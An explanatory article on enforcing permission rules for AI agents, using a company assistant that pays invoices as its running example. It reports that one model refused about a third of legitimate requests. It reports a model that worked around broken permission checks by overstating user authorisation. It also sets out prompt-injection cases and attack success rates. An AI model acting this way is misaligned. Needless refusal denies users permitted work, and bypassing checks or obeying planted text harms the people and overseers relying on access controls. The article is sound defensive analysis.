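Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations. OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra did best, passing 59.8 per cent of pairs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3 per cent, a statistical tie, but the two models failed in opposite ways. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.3 per cent, and the weakest configuration passed 10.3 per cent.

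| | GPT 6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed, all 100 tasks | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Pairs passed, 42 tasks that restrict a read | 72.2% | 10.3% |
| Pairs passed, 58 other tasks | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Unauthorised worlds with a forbidden read and no other harm | 5.7% | 34.3% |
| Legitimate requests explicitly refused or deferred | 31.8% | 7.3% |

Neon searched broadly and early. In almost half of its runs, it opened a protected record before or while looking up the policy, though it never went on to make a forbidden payment or disclosure. Astra usually looked up the policy first and rarely read too much, but it often stopped before reaching the deciding fact and refused work it should have done.

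Across all 11 configurations, Zhao and Lin counted 1,115 violations in the unauthorised worlds. Of these, 78.3 per cent were premature reads, four in five of which came at the agent's first step. Another 12.4 per cent were changes or disclosures made before the agent had enough evidence. Only 9.3 per cent were wrong decisions by an agent that had already consulted the deciding records. The proportions depend on the mix of tasks, and a benchmark with fewer restricted reads would show fewer premature ones.

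Premature reads are the failure that an ordinary access check handles best. A service that holds bank records can refuse to release one until the recipient has passed verification, whatever order the agent makes its calls in. Zhao and Lin draw the same conclusion and treat the agent's judgement as one layer alongside enforcement in the business systems. When they rescored the results without penalising reads that led to no further harm, Neon's score rose to 92.7 per cent. That is only a rough guide to how Neon might do behind such a service, because nobody tested how it behaves after a service refuses a request.

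Enforcement in code helps less with Astra's problem. Not counting the reads against it raises its score only to 64.8 per cent, because no access check can make an agent finish a legitimate payment. Enforcement could still help indirectly, because if the payment service itself refuses unauthorised orders, a mistaken attempt does little harm and the company has less reason to choose a model that holds back.

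Zhao and Lin also investigated why agents read too early. They wrote a separate set of tasks in English and fixed them before running any model. On the 12 tasks that restricted a read, four models passed between 30.6 and 86.1 per cent of pairs unaided. The researchers then added a checklist of about sixty words to the request. The checklist named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether those conditions held. With it, the four models passed between 97.2 and 100 per cent. They could apply the rules once told which ones mattered. Their earlier mistake was failing to recognise that a rule covered the record.

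The checklist experiment is small, and only one of the four models showed an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhao and Lin did not test whether a general reminder to check authorisation first would have worked as well. Their checklist also assumes that somebody knows which conditions apply to each task. Anyone who can list those conditions has already done much of the work of writing the check in code, although a checklist takes less effort and would still prevent some refused calls.

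Zhao and Lin used trial runs on models to decide which tasks to keep in the main set of 100, and they replaced five after seeing results. Because the set was chosen partly for its difficulty, the scores can't be read as the failure rate a company should expect. All 100 tasks were in Chinese. More important for permission rules, the benchmark contains no injected instructions. Some requests are attempts at fraud, but none of the records the agent reads are meant to deceive it.

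### Rules the model has in front of it

If agents fail mainly because they don't find the rule in time, a developer could put the whole rule in the prompt. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the task behind Ana's invoice search, in which a model turns a question into a database query. The study added four roles to each database in Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases and questions. One role could read everything, while the others could read only some tables, only some columns, or very little. The model received the question, the database's structure and the user's permissions, and had to write a query or refuse.

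The researchers compared three designs. In the first, a single model decided whether to allow the request and wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and a second model call checked it against the permissions. In the third, they fine-tuned a model, training it further on examples of permitted and refused requests. The fine-tuned model still received the user's permissions in its prompt, unlike systems that train particular permissions into a model's weights.

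Refusals were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests it refused. On Spider, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 alone and 0.88 with a second call as verifier. The small model Mistral-7B rose from 0.60 to 0.87. But when a small Llama or Mistral model checked GPT-4o-mini's queries, the score fell to about 0.67, worse than with no verifier. Fine-tuning Mistral on Spider produced the best result there, 0.93, but the same model scored only 0.66 on BIRD, whose databases and policies were more complex.

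All three designs did worse as the policies grew longer. With GPT-4o-mini as both writer and verifier, F1 on BIRD fell from 0.90 for policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 for policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that wrongly permitted queries rose from 5.5 to 33.0 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the 97.4 per cent recall in their table for the long policies, which on their definition would mean the verifier caught nearly every forbidden query. The study is good evidence that errors increase with policy length, but it leaves unclear how many were leaks and how many were needless refusals.

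The models it tested are small and old, and current ones would surely do better. But better models could at most match the correct answers, which ordinary code already supplied. To score the models, the researchers needed to know which queries each role was allowed to run, and they got this from a deterministic program that compared the tables and columns in a query with the role's permissions. The policies in BIRD consisted of GRANT statements, the commands an administrator uses to set permissions in PostgreSQL, so the database itself could have enforced them.

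Baracaldo describes a similar case, *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents follow procedures. In one procedure, the agent must confirm that a person is at least 16 and has passed a knowledge test before scheduling their driving test. The agent gets the procedure as text, and the benchmark scores the agent with code for the same procedure. Whenever a benchmark can grade a permission rule this way, a developer could have used similar code to check the rule before allowing the operation.

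Klisura and colleagues' gains from a second call are compatible with Baracaldo's advice never to rely on a model to guard itself, because nobody was attacking the models in the study. A second call catches mistakes, even when the same model makes both calls. Baracaldo is concerned that text that deceives a model once may deceive it again when it checks its own work.

### Judging what to pass on

Code can't fully express the fourth rule in the company's table, which covers confidential matters in emails. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle this kind of rule. The benchmark draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which the appropriateness of sharing information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and under what conditions. For example, a salary figure can go to the payroll office but not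 to a supplier.

Each of the 125 scenarios gives an agent a task such as writing to a manager, a colleague or an outside partner. While gathering material, the agent finds four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four that they should not have. Nine models sent at least one sensitive item in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but passed on only 53 per cent of what the recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93 per cent and sent at least one sensitive item in 27.8 per cent of cases.

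Instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information lowered its violation rate to 21.3 per cent, but also lowered the share of necessary information it conveyed to 81 per cent. Asking it to reason about the sender, the recipient and each item had a similar effect on violations, with a somewhat smaller loss of useful content. Violations almost doubled when users, trying to be helpful, pointed the agent to relevant sources without first removing sensitive ones.

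Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. A language model wrote the scenarios, simulated the office tools and judged the results. Its judgements agreed with people's in 83 to 91 per cent of cases, so small differences between models mean little. The violation rates are still far too high for a company to rely on a model's discretion about salaries. Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning won't solve the problem and that designers should look at the context the model receives. The assistant can't mention Ana's colleagues' salaries to a supplier if it never received them from the payroll database.

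### When somebody attacks the rule

So far the models have failed without anyone planting instructions in what they read. David C's argument, that nothing in a model's design separates data from commands, concerns people who do. The main response from developers has been to train models to rank instructions by their source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states the usual ranking formally:

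system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

The developer's system instructions rank highest, followed by the user's messages, the earlier conversation, and whatever the tools return. Developers train the model on conversations in which these sources conflict, so that it learns to follow the higher-ranked one. An indirect prompt injection succeeds when the model treats text from a tool as an instruction and weighs it against higher-ranked instructions.

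The ranking cannot treat all tool results as mere data. The paper gives the example of an email that reaches an agent whose system instructions forbid sharing project details outside the organisation. If the user asks for a summary, the agent only has to report what the email says. In another situation, the same email implies an instruction to share the details. When Ana asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the amount and account number on it should affect what the assistant does next. The model has to judge how far that influence should extend, and a ranking of sources won't show whether the account number is genuine.

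Four ranks are also too few for many permission rules. Ana and the payroll officer are both users, so the ranking treats their instructions alike. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes numbering instructions so that the one with the lower number takes priority in a conflict. It suggests that the software around the model could assign the numbers according to where each instruction came from. Code would then do the labelling, but the model would still have to obey the labels. The numbers also only determine which of two conflicting instructions to follow, not which files a person may read. An attacker can also falsely claim a higher rank. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which presents a training dataset from OpenAI, reproduces an attack whose text declares that it outranks the developer's instructions.

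Training on that dataset raised a model's robustness score from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. OpenAI published more detailed results for GPT-5 Mini, whose score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 in conflicts between system and user instructions but stayed at 0.86 in conflicts between system and developer instructions. After training, the model refused fewer harmless requests in one test, did about as well as before in science and mathematics, and did somewhat worse in comparisons of general chat quality. The training is clearly worth having, but the model still fails several per cent of the time in tests designed to provoke failure.

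The latest published injection rates are lower in some tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions. Another OpenAI model generated these attacks. Indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded in 2.94 to 3.77 per cent of attempts. The figures, from August 2026, are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, and TechRepublic notes that they are not the probability of a breach in practice.

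Anthropic's results look better still. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, the main figure in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent against the previous model, Opus 4.8. Gray Swan also ran a public competition in indirect injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI institutes.

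Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will meet, seeing none succeed would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3 per cent, and real attackers don't choose at random. Models have continued to improve since July. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injection, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card also cautions, about OpenAI's alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same applies here.

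An attacker may not need to plant anything. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September system card, lists as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 its readiness to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. Ana's remark that the finance director was happy with a payment is such a claim. The review also notes that the model sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task, in part by overstating what the user had authorised.

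Adding a separate model to make the access decision doesn't remove the problem. Baracaldo notes that researchers have also bypassed access checks made by models.

### Small failure rates over many attempts

A company might look at a rate of 0.05 per cent and decide that it can live with it. Whether it can depends on how many times somebody tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

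1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At the 3.77 per cent success rate that OpenAI measured for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, 18 independent attempts would give an attacker about even odds of succeeding at least once. Strangers can make that many attempts in a morning against an assistant that reads every incoming email.

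Repeated attacks are not independent, and treating them as if they were overstates the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack on an older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38 per cent of cases after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts keep failing in them.

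The average success rate of attacks can also understate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt will succeed more often than that rate suggests. A text that works once may also work on the same model at every company that uses it, and attackers can share it, as happened on Telegram with instructions for abusing Meta's assistant. Many companies' systems could then fail at the same time, even if the average rate across all attempts remained tiny.

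An average success rate is therefore a poor basis for a permission rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general point that consistent success over repeated trials matters most in many settings. If Ana asks for €50,000 a thousand times, a payment service that can identify her will refuse every time. Code can be wrong too, and anyone who knows about a flaw can use it every time, as Meta found. But a programmer can find the faulty comparison and correct it for every later request, whereas a model that wrongly allows one attempt in a thousand has no equivalent line to correct.

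### What to leave to the model

Models can still help enforce rules that nobody can write exactly. Baracaldo argues that soft enforcement is the best available way to stop models flattering their users, and that doing without it can be dangerous. The same is true of permission rules that can't be written exactly. For example, a model that reads every invoice might notice that a supplier of office chairs has started billing for legal advice, which no clerk would have thought to write a rule about.

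The company can limit the harm from a mistake by letting the model hold a payment but not release one. The assistant can flag unusual invoices for a clerk, while the payment service applies Ana's limit regardless of the assistant's judgement. An attacker who deceives the assistant then gets past one safeguard but still faces the others. Needless holds also do harm, as Astra's refusals of nearly a third of legitimate requests show, so the clerk needs a quick way to clear them.

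That arrangement doesn't suit every case, because sometimes a refusal does the most harm. Hospitals have long had "break-the-glass" rules that let a doctor who judges that there is an emergency open the chart of another doctor's patient. Baracaldo describes a harder conflict, in which one rule forbids an agent to send emails and another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user may harm themselves. There may be no time to ask anyone. A developer could let the model decide whether to send the alert and have code fix the recipient and the wording. A false alarm would be unpleasant, but neither a mistake nor an attacker could give the agent general permission to send email. Baracaldo regards such conflicts between rules as an open problem, and a fixed alert resolves only the conflicts that someone foresaw.

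Some systems combine code with the model's judgement. Baracaldo mentions Mellea, an IBM tool that divides a complicated instruction into small steps, checks the result of each and repeats those that fail. In other systems, a model drafts the policy for a task and code enforces it. Both approaches rely less on any single answer from the model, though a check can catch only the errors it tests for.

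The company should still tell the assistant about the exact rules. Baracaldo objects to counting instructions as enforcement, but not to using them to guide a model, and Zhao and Lin's checklist suggests that they can prevent many mistakes. If the instructions include Ana's limit, the assistant can explain it to her before she tries to pay €50,000. But if the company later raises the limit to €6,000 and forgets to update the instructions, the assistant may turn down payments that the service would have accepted. Zhao and Lin suggest that tools should show the conditions for access alongside the records. The payment service could similarly report Ana's remaining allowance whenever the assistant requests it, so that the figure is kept in only one place.

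## Carrying the requester's identity and limits to each service

The payment service can report Ana's remaining allowance or enforce it only if it can identify which requests are hers. The assistant currently sends every request under its own service account. The company could instead have the assistant log in as Ana, or issue it a credential that names them both and states what she has asked for.

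### Three credentials for one payment

Suppose Ana again asks the assistant to pay an invoice for €1,200. With the shared service account, the payment service can confirm that the order came from the assistant, but the order isn't linked to Ana's limit, so the service applies the account's €100,000 limit instead. The application holds Ana's login session, so it could check her limit before sending the order, but this works only if every route to the payment service includes the check. A single route without it exposes everything the account can reach, much as Supabase's service_role account exposed the table of access tokens.

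If the assistant uses Ana's own credential, such as her password, the payment service applies her €5,000 limit and the payroll database denies access. This takes little effort to set up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, reports that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common. But the services can't distinguish the assistant from Ana, so they can't apply stricter rules to it, and their logs can't show which of the two made a payment. NIST considers this a particular problem in finance and health care, where people must not be able to deny later what they did. The assistant also receives all of Ana's authority for every task, even when she asks only for a summary of the week's invoices.

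A delegated credential names both Ana and the assistant. It also carries a grant, which defines the part of her authority that she hands over for this task and the conditions on its use. The grant might allow one payment of up to €1,200 to this supplier before the end of the day. The payment service can then check whether Ana may make the requested payment, whether the assistant may act for her, and whether the payment falls within the grant. All three must hold, so the grant can't give the assistant any authority that Ana lacks.

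| | Shared service account | Ana's own credential | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the payment service can identify | The assistant | Ana | Ana and the assistant |
| Ana asks for a €50,000 payment | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ana asks for the payroll file | Database releases it | Database refuses | Database refuses |
| A stranger's email prompts a €4,000 payment to another verified supplier | Pays | Pays | Refuses, because the grant covers one supplier and €1,200 |
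| Whom the log names | The service account | Ana | Ana and the assistant |

The fourth row depends on how closely the grant fits the task. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Text in the PDF leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset, using valid, short-lived credentials with limited scope. Kale concludes that identity controls establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for the action. But the credentials must have been scoped to the agent's whole job, because permission only to read the PDF would have blocked both changes.

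Kale proposes that the software around the model record the operation the user requested, sign the record and send it with every tool call, so that a tool can refuse any other operation. This suits a specific request like Ana's €1,200 payment, but "Deal with today's invoices" specifies no amount or supplier, so somebody still has to decide what it permits.

### Scopes, exchanges and stolen tokens

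Applications usually get delegated credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to a service without giving it their password. Ana approves the access on a page run by an authorization server. The server then issues an access token, a piece of data that the application sends with each request.

A token's permissions are usually scopes, short labels such as "files:read" that the service compares with what the operation requires. Scopes are easy to check but crude, because a label such as "payments:write" covers payments of €12 and €12,000 equally. Dissatisfaction with such labels led to rich authorization requests, according to NIST. With these, the application asks for a structured permission that can specify the type of operation, the amount and the payee. The payment service can enforce those details if its developers have written code to read them.

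In token exchange, a program presents a token it holds to an authorization server and asks for another, addressed to a different service and often with fewer permissions. The new token can name both the user and the program acting for them. The standard also allows a token that names only the user, in which case the receiving service can't tell whether Ana or the assistant made the request. A reviewer of a system that uses token exchange should therefore check whom the new token names.

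Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which, unlike the sender's number in Lampson's system, work for anyone who holds a copy. NIST notes that developers often leave copies in configuration files and logs. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an addition to OAuth, ties a token to a secret key and makes the caller prove that it holds the key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. It doesn't stop an agent that legitimately holds the key from using it for the wrong purpose.

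### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, whose current authorization rules date from July 2026. In the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server is the program that offers the tools, and a client is the program that calls them for a user. Authorization is optional, so a server can follow the protocol without checking who is calling. The rules apply to connections over HTTP. A server that communicates directly with a program on the same machine should take its credentials from its environment instead.

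When the rules do apply, access proceeds in this order:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server. It should also name the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in Ana's browser. It must specify which server the token is for.
3. Ana approves, and the client receives the token. It must send the token with every request.
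4. The server must check that the token was issued specifically for it, and must reject any other.

If the token later lacks the permissions for an operation, the server should specify the missing scopes. The client then requests a new token with both the old scopes and the missing ones, to keep permissions it needs elsewhere. Over a long session, the client's token can therefore accumulate far more permissions than the current task needs. If a server specifies no scopes at the start, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. The protocol's designers intend that list to be minimal, but each server's developer decides what to include.

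The fourth step affects servers that depend on other services. Suppose the assistant calls an invoice server, which needs the payment service to finish the job. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the invoice server from forwarding the token that Ana approved to the payment service. The invoice server must use a separate token, issued by the payment service's own authorization server.

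Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives three reasons why a service should reject tokens issued for another service. If a payment service accepted tokens meant for the invoice server, anyone who obtained one could bypass the invoice server's checks, such as limits on the number of requests. The payment service's log might also attribute the payment to the wrong program. And if several services accept the same token, an intruder who takes over one can use the tokens it receives at the others.

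The ban doesn't guarantee that Ana's name reaches the payment service. An invoice server can comply by using a token issued to its own service account, but this recreates Hardy's problem one step further along. Token exchange can avoid this if the new token names Ana. Glama's design record *ADR-005* describes such a fix in a software project that used to forward tokens. One layer of the new code checks each incoming token's intended recipient, and another exchanges the token when the server needs to call another service.

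The guidance also covers servers that give the client a reference to unfinished work, such as a shopping cart number, which the client returns as an argument in a later call. The server must not treat possession of the reference as proof of identity. It should store the work under a user identifier taken from the verified token, which is the fix that Quarkslab's patient lookup needed.

Other servers use a single identity with an outside service, whichever client is calling. If the service has stored Ana's approval of that identity, a malicious client can use that approval without asking her. The server therefore has to record which clients each user has approved.

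The Agentic AI Foundation observes that the July revision refines long-standing OAuth practice and adds no fundamentally new authorization concepts. Builders can therefore rely on existing experience and software, but the protocol also inherits OAuth's crude scopes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, describe the protocol's scopes as coarse-grained and contrast them with proposals that tie authority to individual operations. A company that wants the €1,200 limit to reach the payment service has to add it itself.

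### Credentials that can only shrink

An agent that hands part of its job to another agent should be able to hand over part of its authority. A Decentralized Identity Foundation report on delegation cites seven properties of everyday sharing that, according to the researcher Marc Stiegler, online systems don't fully support. One is that people can share only some of their permissions.

Exchanging a token for a narrower one achieves this, but requires a call to the authorization server each time. Macaroons, a type of token that Zhou and Zhang mention in connection with a system called CAPMAS, let the holder narrow a token without asking anyone. The service starts with a secret key k and the token's identifier, and computes a signature s₀. Each added condition c produces a new signature from the previous one:

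s₀ = H(k, identifier), s₁ = H(s₀, c₁), s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)

H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose c₁ is "at most €1,200" and c₂ is "this supplier only". The assistant passes on both conditions with s₂ and keeps s₁ to itself. The second agent can add a third condition, but to remove c₂ it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The payment service knows k, so it can repeat the calculation, confirm that nobody has removed a condition, and then check the order against each condition.

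The signatures guarantee only that authority doesn't grow as tokens are passed along. If the first token was too broad, or the assistant added the wrong condition, every later token carries the same mistake. CAPMAS and another system in the survey choose a token's scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions. Zhou and Zhang note that this choice may depend on a model, while cryptography enforces the rule against widening. Two agents could also each spend the same €1,200, so the payment service has to track their combined spending.

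Another approach keeps the credential away from the agent. In MiniScope, an intermediary makes requests for the agent during a session, and the agent never receives a reusable credential. SUDP also ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A custodian program holds the credential, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. In Ana's case, the assistant would send the custodian an order for €1,200, and the custodian would compare it with what she had approved before contacting the payment service.

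If the agent doesn't have the key, text planted in an invoice can't make the agent leak it, but the text can still lead the agent to ask the intermediary for something harmful. An intermediary that adds the key to any request it receives is another confused deputy, so SUDP's comparison of the request with the approved operation matters more than where the key is stored. The arrangement also assumes that the agent can't reach the service any other way.

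### When a limit gets lost in translation

Even when every component checks its credentials properly, a limit can be lost between the user's approval and the service. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary, S, to Alice. The system records the recipient and content correctly in its policy, but then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine, but it would also deliver the summary to Bob. Checking the credential more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't contain the limits.

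They express what went wrong as a condition that a sound system has to meet:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

| Symbol | Meaning | In the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The policy that the user approved | Send S to Alice |
| M(P) | The credentials and checks that implement the policy | A credential for sending mail |
| ℰ(M(P)) | Every effect that those controls allow | Any message to any mailbox |
| α | A translation of those effects into the policy's terms | A delivery to Bob's mailbox becomes "send S to Bob" |
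| ⟦P⟧ | The set of effects that the policy permits | "Send S to Alice" and nothing else |
| ⊆ | Everything on the left also belongs to the set on the right | False, because "send S to Bob" appears only on the left |

The condition covers everything the controls would allow, whether or not the agent ever does it. A test in which the agent writes to Alice as instructed therefore proves little. A reviewer has to ask whether the controls would have stopped the agent from writing to Bob.

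Controls that block too much, or even everything, also satisfy the condition, so it doesn't measure whether the agent is still useful or whether P was what the user wanted. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system show users the limits clearly when asking for approval, and record the version they approved. For a rule about totals, such as Ana's limit of €5,000 a day, the sets have to contain whole sequences of payments, because payments that are each permissible alone may together exceed the limit.

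A program can check the condition automatically only if three requirements are met. The policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects must use terms simple enough for a program to compare. The translation α must err towards listing too many effects, since an omitted effect might be a forbidden one. And no path may bypass the controls, which is complete mediation again. Whether the condition holds can also change after the review. If a developer updates a mail tool so that it also sends its text to an outside service, the left-hand side of the condition gains an effect, though the tool's name and arguments may stay the same.

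Ana's company would make the same mistake if it turned her grant into the scope "payments:write". The payment service would still apply its own €5,000 limit to her, but the €1,200 and the supplier's name would be lost. The company can put both in the token if the payment service can read them. Otherwise, a component in front of the service has to enforce them.

### Chains of agents

Each additional agent is another chance to lose a limit, such as the read-only restriction that disappeared when an invoice-reading agent handed its job to a finance agent. Standards groups are working on remedies. NIST mentions transaction tokens, a specification still in development that would carry details of the original authorization through a chain of people and agents, so that authority narrows as it is passed on.

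*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February, proposed a project on the subject. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, NIST treats delegation from one agent to a second and then a third as an open question. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE now offers a summary of the comments and invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In October, NIST continued its series of posts with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

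Other groups are at a similar stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents depend on "is still maturing in its use and deployment". According to SC Media, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a framework from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes tokens that record who delegated to whom. Organisations don't need to keep the shared account while this work continues. NIST writes that they can already issue narrowly scoped tokens restricted to one service, which would be enough for Ana, one assistant and one payment service.

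The gaps are wider between organisations. A company can require its own agents to use delegated credentials, but it has little control over an agent that a customer brings. If the customer has given that agent their password, the company may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure login, is considering credentials that tie agents to their users, but that this work is at an early stage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

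### Withdrawing a grant

Ana may change her mind, leave the company or discover that an invoice was fraudulent. Withdrawing the grant should then stop the assistant, but many services accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has withdrawn it. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization*, a vendor's guide, compares a token that lasts 24 hours with one that lasts five minutes. A thief can use the first for up to a day, even if its owner has logged out and changed the password. Under the protocol's rules, authorization servers should therefore issue short-lived tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that NIST (2026) finalised broader guidance on protecting tokens in September, which covers issuing, checking and revoking them.

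Withdrawal also has to reach the agents further down the chain. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, records delegations as a graph in which each link is one party's grant to another. Removing a link cuts off an agent only if no independent chain of grants leads to it. If a finance agent works for both Ana and the payroll officer, it keeps the payroll officer's authority after Ana withdraws hers. This is sensible for a shared agent as long as each request identifies whose grant it uses. Otherwise, the agent could finish Ana's cancelled job on the payroll officer's authority.

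How much a withdrawal achieves depends on how far the work has gone.

| When Ana withdraws the grant | What the withdrawal stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not yet read the invoice | The read | Nothing |
| The assistant has read and stored it | Further reads | The stored copy, which needs rules of its own |
| The assistant has submitted the payment order | Another attempt | The order, unless the payment service can cancel it |
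| The assistant has emailed a summary to a supplier | Further emails | The supplier's copy, which nobody can recall |

The third case is harder if the connection failed before the payment service replied. Withdrawing the grant stops the assistant from retrying, but it doesn't show whether the first order went through. Zhou and Zhang advise keeping a record of the order and the grant it relied on until the service confirms the outcome. Until then, the company has to treat the €1,200 as possibly spent.

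## Limiting what reaches the model

Withdrawing Ana's grant can't undo a read that has already happened, so the company should decide what the assistant may read before it reads anything. The assistant then can't disclose a withheld record from its context, whatever instructions a stranger has planted there. But the model may still work out a withheld value from the records it does receive, or may have learned it in training.

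### Searching documents

Companies often connect a model to their documents through retrieval-augmented generation. The application splits the documents into passages and stores a vector for each one, which is a list of numbers representing the passage's meaning. When Ana asks a question, the application finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the context. This search doesn't check whether Ana is allowed to read the passages, so if she asks what the company paid a colleague last month, it may add that colleague's payslip. In tests for *Securing the Agent* (2026), retrieval without a permission check leaked other customers' data in 98 to 100 per cent of probes.

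The application can apply Ana's permissions before the search or after it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the two for an officer who may see only the claims in her own queue. To filter before the search, the application stores the access rules with each passage and searches only the passages that match the officer's permissions. Filtering afterwards is easier to build because the search stays the same, but the search then returns forbidden passages, and only the filter keeps them from the model. The example system filters before the search, filters again afterwards as a backup, and keeps the most sensitive documents in a separate store.

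Studies disagree on how much riskier late filtering is than early filtering. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 studies of how to protect retrieval systems in *Protection Is Not One Event* and concluded that late checks are far riskier. They cite a test in which filtering after the search still exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1 per cent of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested retrieval from the notes an assistant keeps between conversations. Unrestricted search put forbidden items into 82 per cent of contexts, but early and late filtering both let none through. The 86.1 per cent figure may count what the search returned to the application, whereas the memory study counted what reached the model.

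Late filtering can also lose material that the user is allowed to see. If the search returns the 20 closest passages and all of them come from payroll, the filter removes everything and Ana gets no answer, even if the invoice she wanted was the twenty-first. This couldn't happen in the memory study because its eight distracting items were too few to fill the 20 places. Filtering first keeps forbidden items from taking up places. This raised the share of relevant, permitted items that the system found by about 30 percentage points compared with unrestricted search.

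The remaining option is to give the model everything and ask it to withhold what Ana may not see. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave patient records to two small open models and listed in the prompt which fields the user was allowed to see. Llama 3.1 8B still disclosed restricted information in 9.0 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 42.2 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent for both without that list. Larger models should do better, but GPT-5 was far from reliable in the office scenarios that Fu and colleagues tested.

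Using a separate model as the filter has not solved this either. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a model that checks the question and the answer against the user's role. It was right in 85 per cent of cases, and Liu and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter did slightly better. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026) bases its decision on the user's role and their relationship to the document. It never processes the text of the request, so nothing in that text can influence the decision.

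### Copies of permissions and data

An early filter usually works from a copy of the permissions, which can be out of date. If the company stores the list of permitted readers with each passage, changing who may read a folder means rewriting that list on every passage in it. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating the vectors and updating the access rules when a system kept them in separate stores, and no gap when one database updated both together. A gap that short hardly matters, but if a company copies permissions from its file server once a night, Ana can spend all day searching a folder she lost access to that morning. A late filter that checks the few passages found against the current permissions would catch this, which is a good reason to use both filters.

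Deleting a document may not remove every copy of it. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which deleted vectors stayed in the search index until somebody rebuilt it, and an attacker with access to the index could recover some of the original text from them. The attack recovered almost nothing from clinical notes, even without a defence, so the danger depends on the kind of text.

Applications also store their answers to save time and money. Suppose the finance director asks for last month's total salary bill, and the application stores the answer under the wording of the question. If Ana then asks the same question, she gets the stored answer without any retrieval or permission check. The application should store each answer with the permissions required to see the information behind it, and reuse the answer only for people who have those permissions. The same rule should apply to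 the assistant's notes from a conversation with the payroll officer.

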